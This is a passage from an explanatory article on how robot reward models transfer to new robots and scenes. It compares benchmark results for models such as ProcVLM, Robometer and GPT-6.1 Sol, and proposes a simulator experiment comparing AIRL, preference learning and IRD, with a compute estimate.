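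Even scores with the same name are not always comparable. TOPReward's 8B version has a forward-order score of 0.40 on RBM-Eval-OOD and 0.82 on RoboValue. The two benchmarks use different videos and correlation formulas, and Liu and colleagues removed the written timestamps from TOPReward's input.

### New robots and new scenes

The table shows how success discrimination changed with the robot and the scene.

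| Model | Standard | New robot | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcVLM, one-shot | 83.0 | 84.0 | 72.5 |
| ProcVLM, zero-shot | 62.2 | 66.8 | 55.7 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, one-shot | 86.4 | 87.0 | 79.9 |
| Robometer | 81.3 | 85.4 | 79.1 |
| Flora | 90.0 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 90.3 | 88.8 |

One-shot ProcVLM seems to transfer perfectly to a new robot and poorly to a new scene. However, the new robot's recordings may simply be easier to judge, since 18 of the 24 models and versions in the benchmark scored higher on them than on the standard robot's. A retraining test can control for such differences by using the true reward, but this benchmark has no equivalent control.

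The drop in new scenes is clearer, since all seven one-shot entries did worse there. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models rely on how the demonstration looked. That may explain part of one-shot ProcVLM's 10.6-point drop, but the zero-shot version, which had no demonstration, also dropped by 6.5 points. In the new scenes, ProcVLM still did about 17 points better with a demonstration than without one.

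GPT-6.1 Sol was just as good at recognising success on the new robot, but its score for recurring scenes fell from 89.8 to 78.0. One-shot ProcVLM's success discrimination didn't fall on the new robot either, but its score for edited instructions fell from 51.4 to 45.4.

### The missing comparison

RoboValue measures judgements of recorded videos, and Liu and colleagues did not train policies on the scores, so a high rank on its leaderboard is not yet evidence of reward transfer. RoboValue also does not test changes in friction or mass, or blocked paths, which are the changes that most IRL theory is about.

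Few studies test the main families of methods under the same changes. DERAIL compares IRL with preference learning, but on tiny problems. Gleave and colleagues compare AIRL with preference learning in a maze and retrain policies, but they don't test a robot arm. Researchers test IRD on its own gridworlds and reaching tasks, and they mostly compare pretrained models with one another. It is therefore hard to tell whether an engineer with an hour of an operator's time should spend it on demonstrations, comparisons or a careful reward formula, or skip all three and use Robometer.

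A useful experiment could start with the block and the wall in a simulator such as ManiSkill. Its designers would publish a fixed version of the true reward, including a penalty for breakage. AIRL, BC-IRL, preference learning and IRD would each get the same amount of human time in the source, while Robometer would get only an instruction. Each target table would differ from the source in one way, with a slicker surface, a moved wall, a moved mark, a longer arm, or new colours and lighting. Another table would have a glass absent from the source, because without one, IRD's caution could only be a disadvantage. For the moved mark, every method would need the new position as an input.

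The experimenters would run the retraining test and its controls on each table, and report success and breakages separately. Simulated answers with the kinds of errors B-Pref uses would allow many repetitions, and answers from a smaller group of real people could show whether those errors are realistic.

Five methods, six tables, five learned rewards per method and three policies per reward make 450 training runs, not counting the controls. McLean and colleagues needed about six hours on one graphics processor to train a policy on ten Meta-World tasks. At that rate, the 450 runs would take 2,700 processor-hours, or about a week on 16 processors. The actual total would probably be higher, because Robometer has to process video during training and IRD has to solve many planning problems.

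Making the comparison fair would be harder than funding it, because Robometer has already been trained on a million trajectories, while IRD starts with hand-chosen features. The experimenters could run AIRL and preference learning twice, once with object positions and once with images, so that each can be compared with other methods on roughly the same inputs. Before training any policies, they could also score every frozen reward on distinguishing success from failure, telling forward from backward order, and ranking. After training, they could check which of these scores, if any, predicts success on the changed tables.
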